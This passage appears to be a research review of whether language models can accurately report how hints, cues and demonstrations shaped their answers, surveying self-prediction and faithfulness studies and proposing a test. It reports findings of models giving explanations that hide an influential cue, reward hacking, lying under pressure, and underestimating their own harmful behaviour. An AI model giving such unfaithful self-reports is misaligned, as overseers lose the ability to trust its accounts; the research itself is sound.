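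Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models, each on its own replies, changing only the last line to state the measured outcome. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, stayed at chance when each training reply instead ended with the last line from another case chosen at random. Practice in writing such lines was therefore not enough without correct outcomes. Explaining the rule in the prompt, without training, also gave much lower accuracy than fine-tuning.

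These scores look less impressive compared with a simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. That rule scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But when every answer agrees with a suggestion, some would have been the same without it, and the rule can't tell which. The trained models could distinguish these cases, though not perfectly, and most of the trained Qwen3-8B's errors came from confusing agreement with dependence.

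The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. Its benefits partly carried over to question metadata and claims of expertise, neither of which appeared in training, and to prompts in which two sources supported different answers. Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other kinds of information less accurate.

The kinds of information tested did not include demonstrations. Demonstrations would also need a different measure of influence, because labelled reviews usually don't suggest a particular label for the next one. If the reviews change the answer from "mixed" to "negative", the experimenter has no suggested answer to compare it with. She can still remove the reviews and check whether the answer changes, as Zeng and colleagues do, but a model trained to compare its answer with a suggestion may have learned a method that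 doesn't apply to demonstrations.

### What a few report examples could replace

None of these results shows that a few report examples would be enough. Thirty examples with yes-or-no replies carry at most 30 bits of information about how the model behaves. Karvonen and colleagues updated their smaller model's weights using more than a thousand times as many labelled claims. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with instructions and other kinds of training, but not with correct examples in the prompt, so we don't know how much of the gap such examples would have closed.

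Some of the benefits of training probably need little data. Report examples can show the required format, which accounted for more than half of the gain in two of Zeng and colleagues' models. They can also show how often each reply is correct. If 10 of 100 answers flip, a model that always predicts a flip, as the untrained Qwen3-8B almost did on hints, is 10% accurate. If a few report examples, mostly ending in "no", lead it to always predict "no flip", its accuracy rises to 90%, but it now misses every flip and its skill score is zero.

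Examples could help more if the model can already rank the cases. In the invented case with four probabilities, lowering the threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise accuracy from 50% to 100%. A few report examples might have a similar effect on a model like Qwen3.5-397B, which answered "yes" too rarely. The examples would then be drawing on an ability the model already had. That ability need not involve inner access, since neither Zeng and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues found that models consistently predicted themselves better than other models with the same training predicted them.

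Learning the model's particular habits is harder. The model can learn something about similar instructions from an example where it ignored an instruction to give a smaller number, but very little about whether four reviews in the prompt will change its label for a fifth. The examples would have to cover the ways demonstrations affect that model, such as by limiting the labels it uses or suggesting a rule, and include cases where demonstrations make no difference.

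Using planted hints as the report examples could even make the model's reports worse, though hints are an obvious choice because they are easy to write and their effects are easy to measure. If several hint examples teach the model to look for a recommended answer, it may reply "no" whenever the demonstrations don't contain one, even when the demonstrations have changed its answer.

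## Does a model predict itself better than an informed observer?

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which volunteers memorised word pairs and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Volunteers who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but they tended to give other reasons for their choice, such as Tide being the best-known brand. Nisbett and Wilson also described the experiment to outsiders and asked which word pairs would affect which answers. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the volunteers' own guesses but bore no relation to the measured effects.

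Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the volunteers had not observed what caused their answers, but had relied on common beliefs about what influences people, which the outsiders shared. The volunteers' reports alone would not have shown this, because an explanation can sound equally convincing whether or not it comes from introspection.

The same comparison applies to language models. If a model reads the influence of its demonstrations from its hidden states, it should predict flips better than an observer who has only the visible text and some knowledge of how the model behaves. Such an observer should do about as well if the model works from the text or from learned habits. The meaning of a tie depends on how accurate both are. Nisbett and Wilson's two groups both did badly, so neither had much useful information. If a model and an observer are both right in 80 of 100 cases, the model may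 still have internal information that duplicates what the observer found in the text, so the tie neither supports nor disproves inner access.

### What the observer is allowed to know

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) says that a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. The experiments use records of the first model's behaviour in place of its full training data.

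*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares a model with others that have nearly identical internal knowledge. The closest is a twin trained the same way from a different random starting point. The paper tests whether a model's reports fit its own behaviour better than they fit the twin's. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in a separate paper on privileged self-access, let the outside observer use any method that needs no more computation than the self-report.

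The same replies can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. Suppose a model sees 100 prompts, each with four labelled reviews, and correctly predicts in 80 cases whether deleting the reviews would flip its answer. A stronger model that has studied thousands of records of the first model's behaviour gets only 65 right. By Binder and colleagues' standard, the first model has privileged access. But if its replies also match what its twin does in 80 cases, they contain nothing specific to the model and fail Song, Mahowald and Hu's test. If an outsider could get 90 right by deleting the reviews and running each prompt once, the replies would also fail Song, Lederman and colleagues' test.

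Comparing a model with a nearly identical twin can wrongly rule out inner access. If identical twins both have a headache and each says so, each report is also true of the other twin, even though each felt their own pain. Similarly, two nearly identical models might each derive the influence of the demonstrations from their own hidden states and give the same correct reply. The twin test shows whether a report captures what is specific to that model, which is a narrower question than whether the report came from inside it.

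### Predicting a short answer

The clearest advantage for self-prediction comes from Binder and colleagues' main experiment. They showed a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character of its reply if asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to respond without writing out its reasoning. They fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, then tested it on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. As the observer, they used a different model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers about the first model.

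Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model beat the other at predicting itself, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain them either, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

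Binder and colleagues also compared the probabilities in the models' predictions with how often each answer occurred. If a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give "a" a probability of 70% when predicting the second character of its answer. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they did not reveal these proportions. On lists of animals, self-prediction training still reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training to predict another model reduced it only to 21.3. Llama showed no clear advantage of this kind when predicting whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be among certain options, a task that is closer to predicting a review's label than the second-character task is.

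Before training, only GPT-4o predicted itself better than a dummy predictor did, and only slightly. Even after training, GPT-3.5's advantage was just 0.8 percentage points. Models also failed on questions about longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then works out the requested property, though they did not test this. This mechanism would explain the failures on long replies, which a model can't produce within the computation for a single word. It would also explain the advantage over the observer, which has to simulate the target with different weights.

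### Predicting whether an answer will change

The main claim of *Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, is that models have privileged access, but Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding none. The two statements are about different experiments, and Karvonen and colleagues limit theirs to hints. In a smaller experiment, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a stated opinion would influence their answer, and whether they would change their answer if the user asked "Are you sure?". On the second question, Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. Both had learned something about Llama, since the dummy predictor scored 50%, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

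This is fairly weak evidence about hints. Binder and colleagues say they found no advantage for stated opinions either, but they give figures only for "Are you sure?", and only for predictions about Llama. That question also doesn't suggest a particular answer, and the user asks it after the model has replied, whereas removing a hint or a set of demonstrations changes the input before the model answers.

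Karvonen and colleagues ran a larger test with edits to real conversations. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how an edit would change a model's behaviour. Each model served in turn as the target, and both trained on the same 23,944 claims about the target before judging about 1,400 to 1,500 new ones. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

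*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li and colleagues, 2025) did find privileged access when models predicted the effect of removing a hint, according to Karvonen and colleagues. That study used the same two models, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure of the reason, but suggest that the effect may be fragile or that varied edits require more training data. On the second explanation, both predictors must first learn how the target usually behaves, and only then can the target benefit from privileged access. A model can quickly learn its usual response to one kind of hint, but 23,944 claims about very different conversations may not be enough.

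They also compared their trained models with Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no training on the target's behaviour. For cues in multiple-choice questions, Opus was right about Qwen3-8B 83% of the time, while the trained Qwen3-8B was right about itself only 65% of the time. Opus also predicted the much larger Qwen3.5-397B more accurately than that model predicted itself, on both kinds of hint. Qwen3-8B beat Opus only on users' opinions, by 87% to 78%. That result isn't good evidence of inner access, because Qwen3-8B had learned from tens of thousands of claims about itself and Opus had not.

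Zeng and colleagues got mixed results when they had models estimate how often an edit would flip an answer. After training, Qwen predicted how often Llama's answers would flip better than Llama did. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, however, each had an advantage in predicting their own flips.

The stronger model's success doesn't rule out privileged access in the weaker one, because general ability can hide it. Suppose two models have these invented accuracies:

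| Predictor | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80% | 75% |
| Llama | 70% | 72% |

Qwen predicts Llama better than Llama does. But Llama is 10 points behind on Qwen's behaviour and only 3 points behind on its own, which suggests that it has some advantage at predicting itself. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out general differences in ability:

average own-model advantage = ½ × [(80 − 70) + (72 − 75)] = 3.5 percentage points

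The same calculation on Binder and colleagues' results for Llama and GPT-4o gives about 15 points. An advantage that large would be hard to miss, but a difference in ability could mask a small one if an experimenter looked at only one target.

An observer can also be a simple rule. Zhou and colleagues tried one that attributes the model's answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two agree. Their trained models were better than the rule at identifying which of the agreeing answers depended on the suggestion. But an observer who can judge how hard a question is could also guess whether the model would have answered correctly without the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect.

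### Comparing nearly identical models

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models without training them. They used the probabilities each model gave to two sentences to measure how strongly it preferred one over the other, and then asked the model which sentence was better or more grammatical. In a second experiment, they did the same for the next word of a text. The models had 1.5 to 405 billion weights and included versions that differed only in their random starting point.

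Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement was only about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then tested whether a model's stated judgements followed its own probabilities more closely than those of other models. On 294 sentence pairs with some disagreement, the judgements did not fit the model's own probabilities significantly better than those of its twins or others in its family. Only the fit to unrelated models' probabilities differed significantly from the fit to the model's own. The word experiment didn't show convincing evidence of privileged access either.

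Part of this analysis may be too strict, however. Song, Mahowald and Hu also measured the similarity of two models by how strongly their probabilities correlate, and looked for an advantage beyond what similarity predicts. Suppose model A's stated judgements are an accurate reading of its own preferences plus unrelated noise. Let *r* be their correlation with A's own preferences, and *s* the correlation between A's preferences and B's. Then

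correlation between A's judgements and B's preferences = *r* × *s*

If *r* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.9, the result is 0.36. This result rises linearly as B becomes more similar to A, reaching 0.4, the value for A itself. A regression that controls for similarity would therefore show no extra advantage for A, even though A's judgements came entirely from its own preferences.

Comparing types of model, such as twins and members of the same family, avoids this problem. But if the twin is as similar as in this example, the expected gap is only 0.04, which is easy to miss. The result for models in the same family is more informative because they are usually less similar, so real inner access should produce a wider gap. These judgements are also about language in general, on which most competent models agree, rather than the effects of changing a prompt.

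### Putting a model's own record in the prompt

In these comparisons, the models learned about the target through fine-tuning or had no special preparation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) instead put information about the target in the prompt. They measured nine kinds of behaviour, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), lying under pressure, and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. For the last, they measured how often a model gave in on questions from each of many academic subjects, then asked the model to predict its own rates.

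Each model's score was the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates, so a model did well if it predicted higher rates where a behaviour was more common. The comparison has twelve entries from nine models, because three frontier models were tested both with and without written reasoning. The table shows average correlations.

| Information in the prompt | Model, about itself | Same model, about AI in general | Other models, about themselves | Outside analyst |
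|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | +0.19 | – | – | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | – |

The test in the second row is the closest of these to using report examples. A model predicted its own behaviour better when the prompt included its measured rates than from a description alone. The gain was largest for reward hacking, where the correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.44, and for giving in to objections, where it rose from 0.03 to 0.38. But the outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the model's behaviour better from the same record. Claude's greater ability can't be the whole explanation, because models were also no better at using their own records than other models' records. Examples of a model's behaviour seem to help any reader predict it.

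The third row is harder to interpret because the figure for other models is an average of their answers, and averaging removes some random error. Comparing individual models is fairer. Each model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25, a very small difference.

A tie also says little if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each behaviour is specific to a model:

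model-specific share = 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub> / *c*)²

Here *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If *r*<sub>pool</sub> is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 0.44. Estimates of the share ranged from about 0.04, for which academic subjects a model finds hard, to about 0.97, for some tests of whether AI agents follow a policy.

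The policy tests should therefore be the most likely to reveal self-knowledge. In two of them, models given the test questions scored 0.11 and 0.22 when asked about themselves, and −0.09 and 0.02 when asked about AI in general. But other models' answers about themselves predicted the same behaviour about as well (0.24 and 0.21). The models also saw only the start of each task, so they may have failed because a long interaction is hard to predict.

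Asking about "you" did change the size of the predictions. Given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI in general. This bias doesn't affect the correlations if it is the same in every situation, but it would matter to someone who wants to know how often a model will misbehave.

Blandfort and Pawar ask about tendencies across many situations. As they point out, no single run of the model contains such a tendency, so the model can't read it from its current hidden states. A question about whether four reviews changed the answer the model just gave concerns one run, which may have left a trace in those states. Blandfort and Pawar's result is therefore stronger evidence about what examples in the prompt teach than about whether a model can detect the influence of its demonstrations.

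### Why the results conflict

The tests differ in what the model had to predict and in how the predictors learned about the target.

| Study | Prediction | Source of information about the target | Advantage over observer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Property of a short answer | Fine-tuning | Yes, 13 to 17 points for Llama and GPT-4o |
| Binder and colleagues | Effect of "Are you sure?" | Fine-tuning | No |
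| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Fine-tuning | Yes, according to Karvonen and colleagues |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of varied edits | Fine-tuning | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit flips the answer | Fine-tuning | Depends on the pair of models |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | Preference between sentences or words | None | No |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour across situations | Descriptions, test questions or past rates in the prompt | No |

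The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. In Binder and colleagues' successful test, the model only had to process the quoted prompt as usual and report something about the start of its answer, such as the second character, which an observer could not easily guess from the text. To predict a flip, a model has to compare its answers to two prompts, and the text often gives an observer useful clues. For example, a user's opinion is more likely to sway a model on a doubtful case than on an obvious one, and any capable reader can tell doubtful cases from obvious ones.

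Li and colleagues' result doesn't fit this explanation, since predicting the effect of removing a hint also requires a comparison. But a narrow set of hints may make that comparison easier to learn, because the model can identify which answer the hint supports and only has to predict whether it would give that answer without the hint.

The comparison also depends on the observer's training and ability. An observer may predict worse only because it hasn't been trained on the target's behaviour, while a much stronger one may predict better because it interprets the text more accurately. Training both predictors on the same records helps with the first problem but not the second. Using a very similar model as the observer makes their abilities more equal, but leaves fewer differences in behaviour that could give the target an advantage. Such similarity may also explain why another model's explanations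 worked almost as well as a model's own in Mayne and colleagues' study.

Predicting the effect of removing demonstrations partly resembles both kinds of question. The answer is often a single label, and Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might be able to simulate short answers within one step of computation. But in their experiments, the hypothetical prompt appeared exactly as the model would have received it, with no demonstrations to ignore.

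## Do reports follow the behaviour when the behaviour changes?

Further training can turn a correct self-report into a wrong one. Suppose a model labels the fifth review "negative" with the four demonstrations and "mixed" without them, and correctly replies "yes" when asked whether removing them would change its answer. Its developers then train it on other reviews, after which it answers "negative" either way, so the correct reply is now "no". A model that had memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would still reply "yes", while one that works out the reply from its current computation should switch to "no" without being told about the change. This test doesn't need a second model as an observer, unlike a test for privileged access.

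### A model retrained on another model's answers

Binder and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-4o after it had learned to predict properties of its own short answers. They fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. The new data contained no questions about the model itself, but training on them changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. For example, if it used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China", its prediction of the second character should change from "o" to "h".

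On new prompts where the answer had changed, the predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they moved in the right direction, although nearly two-thirds were wrong. GPT-4 gave similar results, but GPT-3.5 gave weak ones.

The second round of training may simply have made the model more predictable. To control for this, Binder and colleagues adjusted the test set so that a dummy predictor did equally well before and after the change. The model's predictions still fitted its new behaviour better than the old. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to predict themselves, self-reports on one test improved, but so did predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models. The training had made the models' behaviour more typical and so easier to predict, which accounted for part of the apparent gain.

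The model might also have learned simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a list. Binder and colleagues reply that another model would have learned such rules too, but their evidence comes from the earlier comparison between models. They did not train an observer on Claude's 1,000 answers and ask it to predict the changed GPT-4o, so they can only assume that the observer would have done worse. With more than 1,000 answers, the models also began to lose their ability to predict themselves.

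### Training on out-of-date explanations

Guo and colleagues ran a test closer to removing demonstrations, since their models had to state what deleting a cue would do. In the first task, the cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as "Hint: A". In the second, models judged who was in the wrong in a Reddit post, and the cue was an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person. In the third, the cue described the user's role, which could affect whether the model refused a request.

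1. Run the original model, Qwen3-8B, on each prompt with and without the cue. Write an explanation that describes the result, such as "The response would change to B".
2. Train the model to give these explanations when asked about the effect of removing the cue. A penalty keeps its ordinary answers close to the original model's.
3. Run the trained model on new prompts with and without the cue. Some of its answers differ from the original model's despite the penalty, so write a second set of explanations for its current behaviour.
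4. Ask the trained model to explain the new cases, and count how many of its explanations match each set.

Training in step 2 minimises

loss = average of [−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + λ × average of KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))

In the first term, *q* is the question about the cue, *e* is the explanation based on the original model, and *p* is the probability that the model in training gives it. This term falls as the model becomes more likely to give that explanation. The second term, the penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities for its answer *y* to prompt *x* have moved from the original probabilities *p*₀. If the original model answers "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20%, and the trained model is evenly split, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the probabilities haven't changed, the divergence is zero.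 The number λ sets the weight of the penalty and was 1 in the main experiment.

Both terms take their targets from the original model, so training doesn't reward the model for describing its current behaviour where that has changed. Yet on the multiple-choice task, its explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the explanations for the current and original behaviour differed, the model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time for multiple choice, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this match with current behaviour *introspective coupling*. They also found it on the multiple-choice task in four other models, with 4 to 32 billion weights.

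To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B was trained on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly only 78.5% of the time, while the trained model explained itself correctly 88% of the time.

However, a match between explanations and behaviour doesn't show which one changed to fit the other. Training a model on explanations changes weights that also produce its answers. If the training leads the model to say that a hint makes no difference to its answer to a certain question, it could also make the model ignore the hint on that question. The behaviour would then have changed to fit the report.

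A further experiment makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation. Guo and colleagues changed a model's behaviour directly by training it on answers to invented multiple-choice questions about nonsense topics such as pseudoalloy microphases, while also training it to explain the effect of hints on real questions. Its training included no explanations for the nonsense questions, but it correctly explained how hints affected its answers to them 90.5% of the time. A model without the nonsense training did no better than chance at explaining this model's behaviour.

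The model also explained 79.8% of cases correctly on nonsense questions it had never seen. It followed the hints on these questions, so it had to name the arbitrary answer it would give without them to explain their effect. An observer would find little in the text to help predict that answer, and the model could not have memorised it.

### When the explanations stay behind

Without the penalty, the result reverses, and the explanations fit the original behaviour better than the current behaviour, as one would expect if the reports were memorised. The explanations used in training were the same, but the unpenalised model had changed more. Late in training, only about 54% of its pairs of answers on the multiple-choice task (with and without the hint) still matched the original model's, compared with about 86% for the penalised model.

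Guo and colleagues suggest that coupling depends on whether the training explanations remain mostly true of the model as it changes. As evidence, they report that even a small penalty (λ of about 0.005) produced coupling. In another experiment, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% agreed, but at 60% or less the model's explanations fitted neither its current nor its original behaviour well.

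They then replaced Qwen's explanations with ones that described Llama-3.1-8B, while the penalty still kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. The explanations for the two models agreed in only 53% of cases. Qwen's reports still matched its current behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Since 53% is below the apparent threshold of 70%, that threshold can't be general. The experiment that produced the threshold used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times higher than usual, because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual rate.

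Guo and colleagues point out that the learning rate also provides evidence against the hypothesis. Higher rates moved the model further from its original behaviour, so the fixed explanations became less true of it. Coupling should then have weakened, but the advantage for current behaviour grew. Some growth is expected, because the two sets of explanations can disagree in more cases when behaviour changes more. But the hypothesis predicts that the advantage should eventually disappear, and it didn't. Accuracy fell against both sets, but faster against the original one.

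The amount of change also doesn't explain the results when Guo and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Behaviour changed with every size of adapter, but coupling between reports and behaviour appeared only with the larger ones. They conclude that several factors probably interact.

### Copying hidden states from one run to another

Coupling could arise if the computation that produces the report learned to reuse the computation that produces the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, in which an experimenter copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one but not the other. They copied the hidden state at one layer and one position in the text from the first run into the second, and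 measured

effect = (ℓ<sub>patched</sub> − ℓ<sub>target</sub>) / (ℓ<sub>source</sub> − ℓ<sub>target</sub>)

Here ℓ is the score the model gives the relevant output before converting scores into probabilities. If the score is 2 in the source run, −1 in the target run and 0.5 after patching, the effect is 1.5/3, or 0.5. An effect of 0 means the copied state did not change the score, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's score.

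The researchers patched the model's internal states both when it was answering the question and when it was explaining the hint's effect. They could patch the same positions in both cases because the explanation prompt begins with the full question. Across layers and positions, the effects of patching on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the coupled model, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the states that determine the coupled model's answer also shape its explanation.

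That correlation is for the answer *with* the hint, but the effect of removing a hint also depends on the answer without it. For the answer without the hint, the correlation was positive only when the researchers copied states from a question where the hint mattered to one where it didn't. They found no such correlation when copying in the other direction and could not explain why. The measurement was also noisier. This leaves a substantial gap in the evidence about removing demonstrations.

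### What internal evidence can establish

Inserting a hidden state from another run can change an explanation regardless of what the state represents. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested for this with multiple-choice questions preceded by the claim that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. The claim made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but at most 6.4% of their explanations attributed the answer to the claim.

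Eftekharizadeh copied hidden states from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. When the expert had named the same option in both runs, the effect on the explanation was 0.194. The effect was nearly as large, 0.189, when the copied states came from a run in which the expert had named a different option, so the first result alone does not show that the explanation used the cue.

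A second control gave similar reason for caution. In a small Llama model, a direction in the hidden states encoded very accurately which option the expert had named, and removing it had a small but measurable effect on the explanation. But removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect. One result in a fourth model passed the controls, although its edits were roughly three to twelve times as large as those in the controls. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a failed control leaves open whether the explanation uses the cue.

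Guo and colleagues' evidence is less exposed to this problem. If any foreign hidden state could produce their correlation, it should have been about as high in the unpenalised model, which had also learned to give explanations. They don't seem to have tried copying states from a different question with the same outcome, a further control that should not alter the report of whether the answer changes. The two papers don't conflict, because Eftekharizadeh's models had no training in explaining themselves, and the correlation was also low in Guo and colleagues' untrained model.

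Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for internal differences between models with accurate and inaccurate reports. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, even if it isn't grounded. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character gave a secret, randomly chosen weight to each of five features, such as price and noise, so common sense could not reveal the weights. The models saw only examples of choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked for the weights and computed

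faithfulness = correlation between the weights implied by the model's choices and the weights it reports

Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices followed the secret weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. Later these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had never trained on a report, so reports can catch up with new behaviour without such training, but they may lag well behind it. Smaller Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

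In the later version of the 32B model, the learned preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than before. Atkinson and colleagues also trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14B model's 40 layers, and its reports became much more faithful than when they trained all 40. They suggest that a preference must be available early enough in the layers for the model to put it into words using an ability it already has.

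They then estimated how much each of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and calculated how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 faithful models and 0.08 in 32 unfaithful ones. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. The faithful models were all built on the later version of the 32B model and the unfaithful ones on the earlier version, which may account for part of the difference. Within one model, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness across 100 characters was only 0.197. Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility of a correct confabulator, a model whose reports are accurate but come from a separate process.

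### From trained weights to report examples

All the positive results here come from models whose weights had changed. Training can connect the computation behind an answer to the computation behind a report, but examples of reports in the prompt can only use connections that already exist.

Guo and colleagues provide one piece of direct evidence, though they present it only as a baseline. They gave the original Qwen3-8B a few-shot prompt for the same explanation tasks. In only 14 to 18% of cases did it correctly state both whether the answer would change without the cue and what that answer would be. The Reddit and refusal tasks have only four such combinations, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. The model may therefore have misunderstood what to report. On the nonsense questions, for example, it often named the hinted answer instead of the one it would give without the hint.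 There is no zero-shot score to compare against, so the examples might have helped a little, or not at all.

This result counts against the optimistic view, but it comes from a small model. Atkinson and colleagues found faithful reports without report training only in their largest models, so larger models may already have more connections that examples can use. But Karvonen and colleagues note that, as far as they know, no earlier training in causal self-reports had carried over to an entirely new setting. Each of Guo and colleagues' models also learned to explain only one kind of cue.

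A version of their experiment for report examples would prompt the current model with replies that were correct for an earlier version of it. If the current model's reports matched its own behaviour where the two versions differ, it would be doing more than copying the examples. The reports of Konrad's untrained models moved towards misleading examples instead, but those models could barely predict their own answers. Nobody seems to have run this test on a model that can predict its own answers.

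## A test that removes the demonstrations

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have asked a model what it would answer without its demonstrations and then deleted them to check. Researchers have done each step separately. *DETAIL* (2024) deleted up to half of the 20 demonstrations in a prompt, choosing them by an estimate of how much each one contributed. Accuracy was lowest when the deleted demonstrations had high estimates, but the study didn't ask the models to predict this. Zeng and colleagues asked for predictions, but none of their 17 hand-written edits deletes demonstrations. The kinds of information that Zhou and colleagues added and removed don't include demonstrations either.

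### Models that predict the effect of a missing input

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* combines both halves, but uses pictures and text instead of demonstrations. It tested ten vision-language models (which accept images as well as text), including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each task had two inputs, such as a film's plot and its poster. The researchers first withheld one input, and the model gave its answer and predicted the answer it would give with both. They then supplied the missing input. The table gives the median share of answers that changed.

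| Task | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Name a film's genres from its plot and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Classify a function as even, odd or neither from its formula and graph | 0% | 7.4% |
| Find the maximum flow through a network from a table and a drawing | 0% | 34.4% |
| Answer a question about a driving scene from two sets of camera images | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the model predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

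The study also tested removing an input, which is closer to deleting demonstrations. Models that saw both a film's plot and its poster predicted the genres they would have listed from each alone. The published shares imply that they expected a different list in 23% of cases without the poster and 63% without the plot. The list actually changed in 55% and 63% of cases, respectively. The models greatly underestimated how often removing the poster would change their answers. They were right about how often removing the plot would, though not necessarily about which films it would affect.

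But the film figures exaggerate the effect of the inputs. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, and for the eight open models, just adding the request for a self-report changed the list in about 60% of cases with one input. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the restored input from the models' sensitivity to any change in the prompt. A much looser rule treated two lists as the same if they shared at least half of their combined genres. Under that rule, the measured rate of change for the open models fell from 72.1% to 22.1%. The rate they predicted fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, so they still expected far too little change.

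A test with demonstrations can avoid some of these problems by using one-word labels and adding a run with irrelevant text. The design proposed below combines controls from existing studies, and nobody has run it.

### Measuring the flips

The task is again to label customer reviews, but with three permitted labels: "negative", "mixed" and "positive". The third label makes it possible to test separately whether a model can name its new answer, because with only two labels, predicting a change also identifies the new answer.

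1. Write 47 sets of four labelled reviews to serve as demonstrations, and collect a large pool of other reviews to use as questions. Every prompt lists the permitted labels.
2. Run each question 30 times with its demonstrations and 30 times without them.
3. Count a flip if the most common answer changes and the original answer's share moves by at least 50 percentage points. Count a non-flip if the most common answer stays the same and its share moves by 15 points or less. Drop the other cases. These thresholds come from Karvonen and colleagues.
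4. Select equal numbers of flips and non-flips, so that the dummy predictor scores 50%.
5. Run each selected question 30 more times with neutral text in place of the demonstrations, such as an equally long passage about bridges.

Zeng and colleagues limited the cost of ranking 18 models by running each prompt only once, but a single run can give the wrong label.

The neutral text helps identify what caused a flip. Suppose the model answers "negative" with the demonstrations and "mixed" without them. If it also answers "mixed" after the passage about bridges, the content of the demonstrations probably caused the flip. If it answers "negative" after that passage, any text of that length may be enough to change the answer. The correct reply to "Would your answer change?" is yes in both cases, but the analysis should separate them because only the first can test whether the model detects the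 influence of labelled examples.

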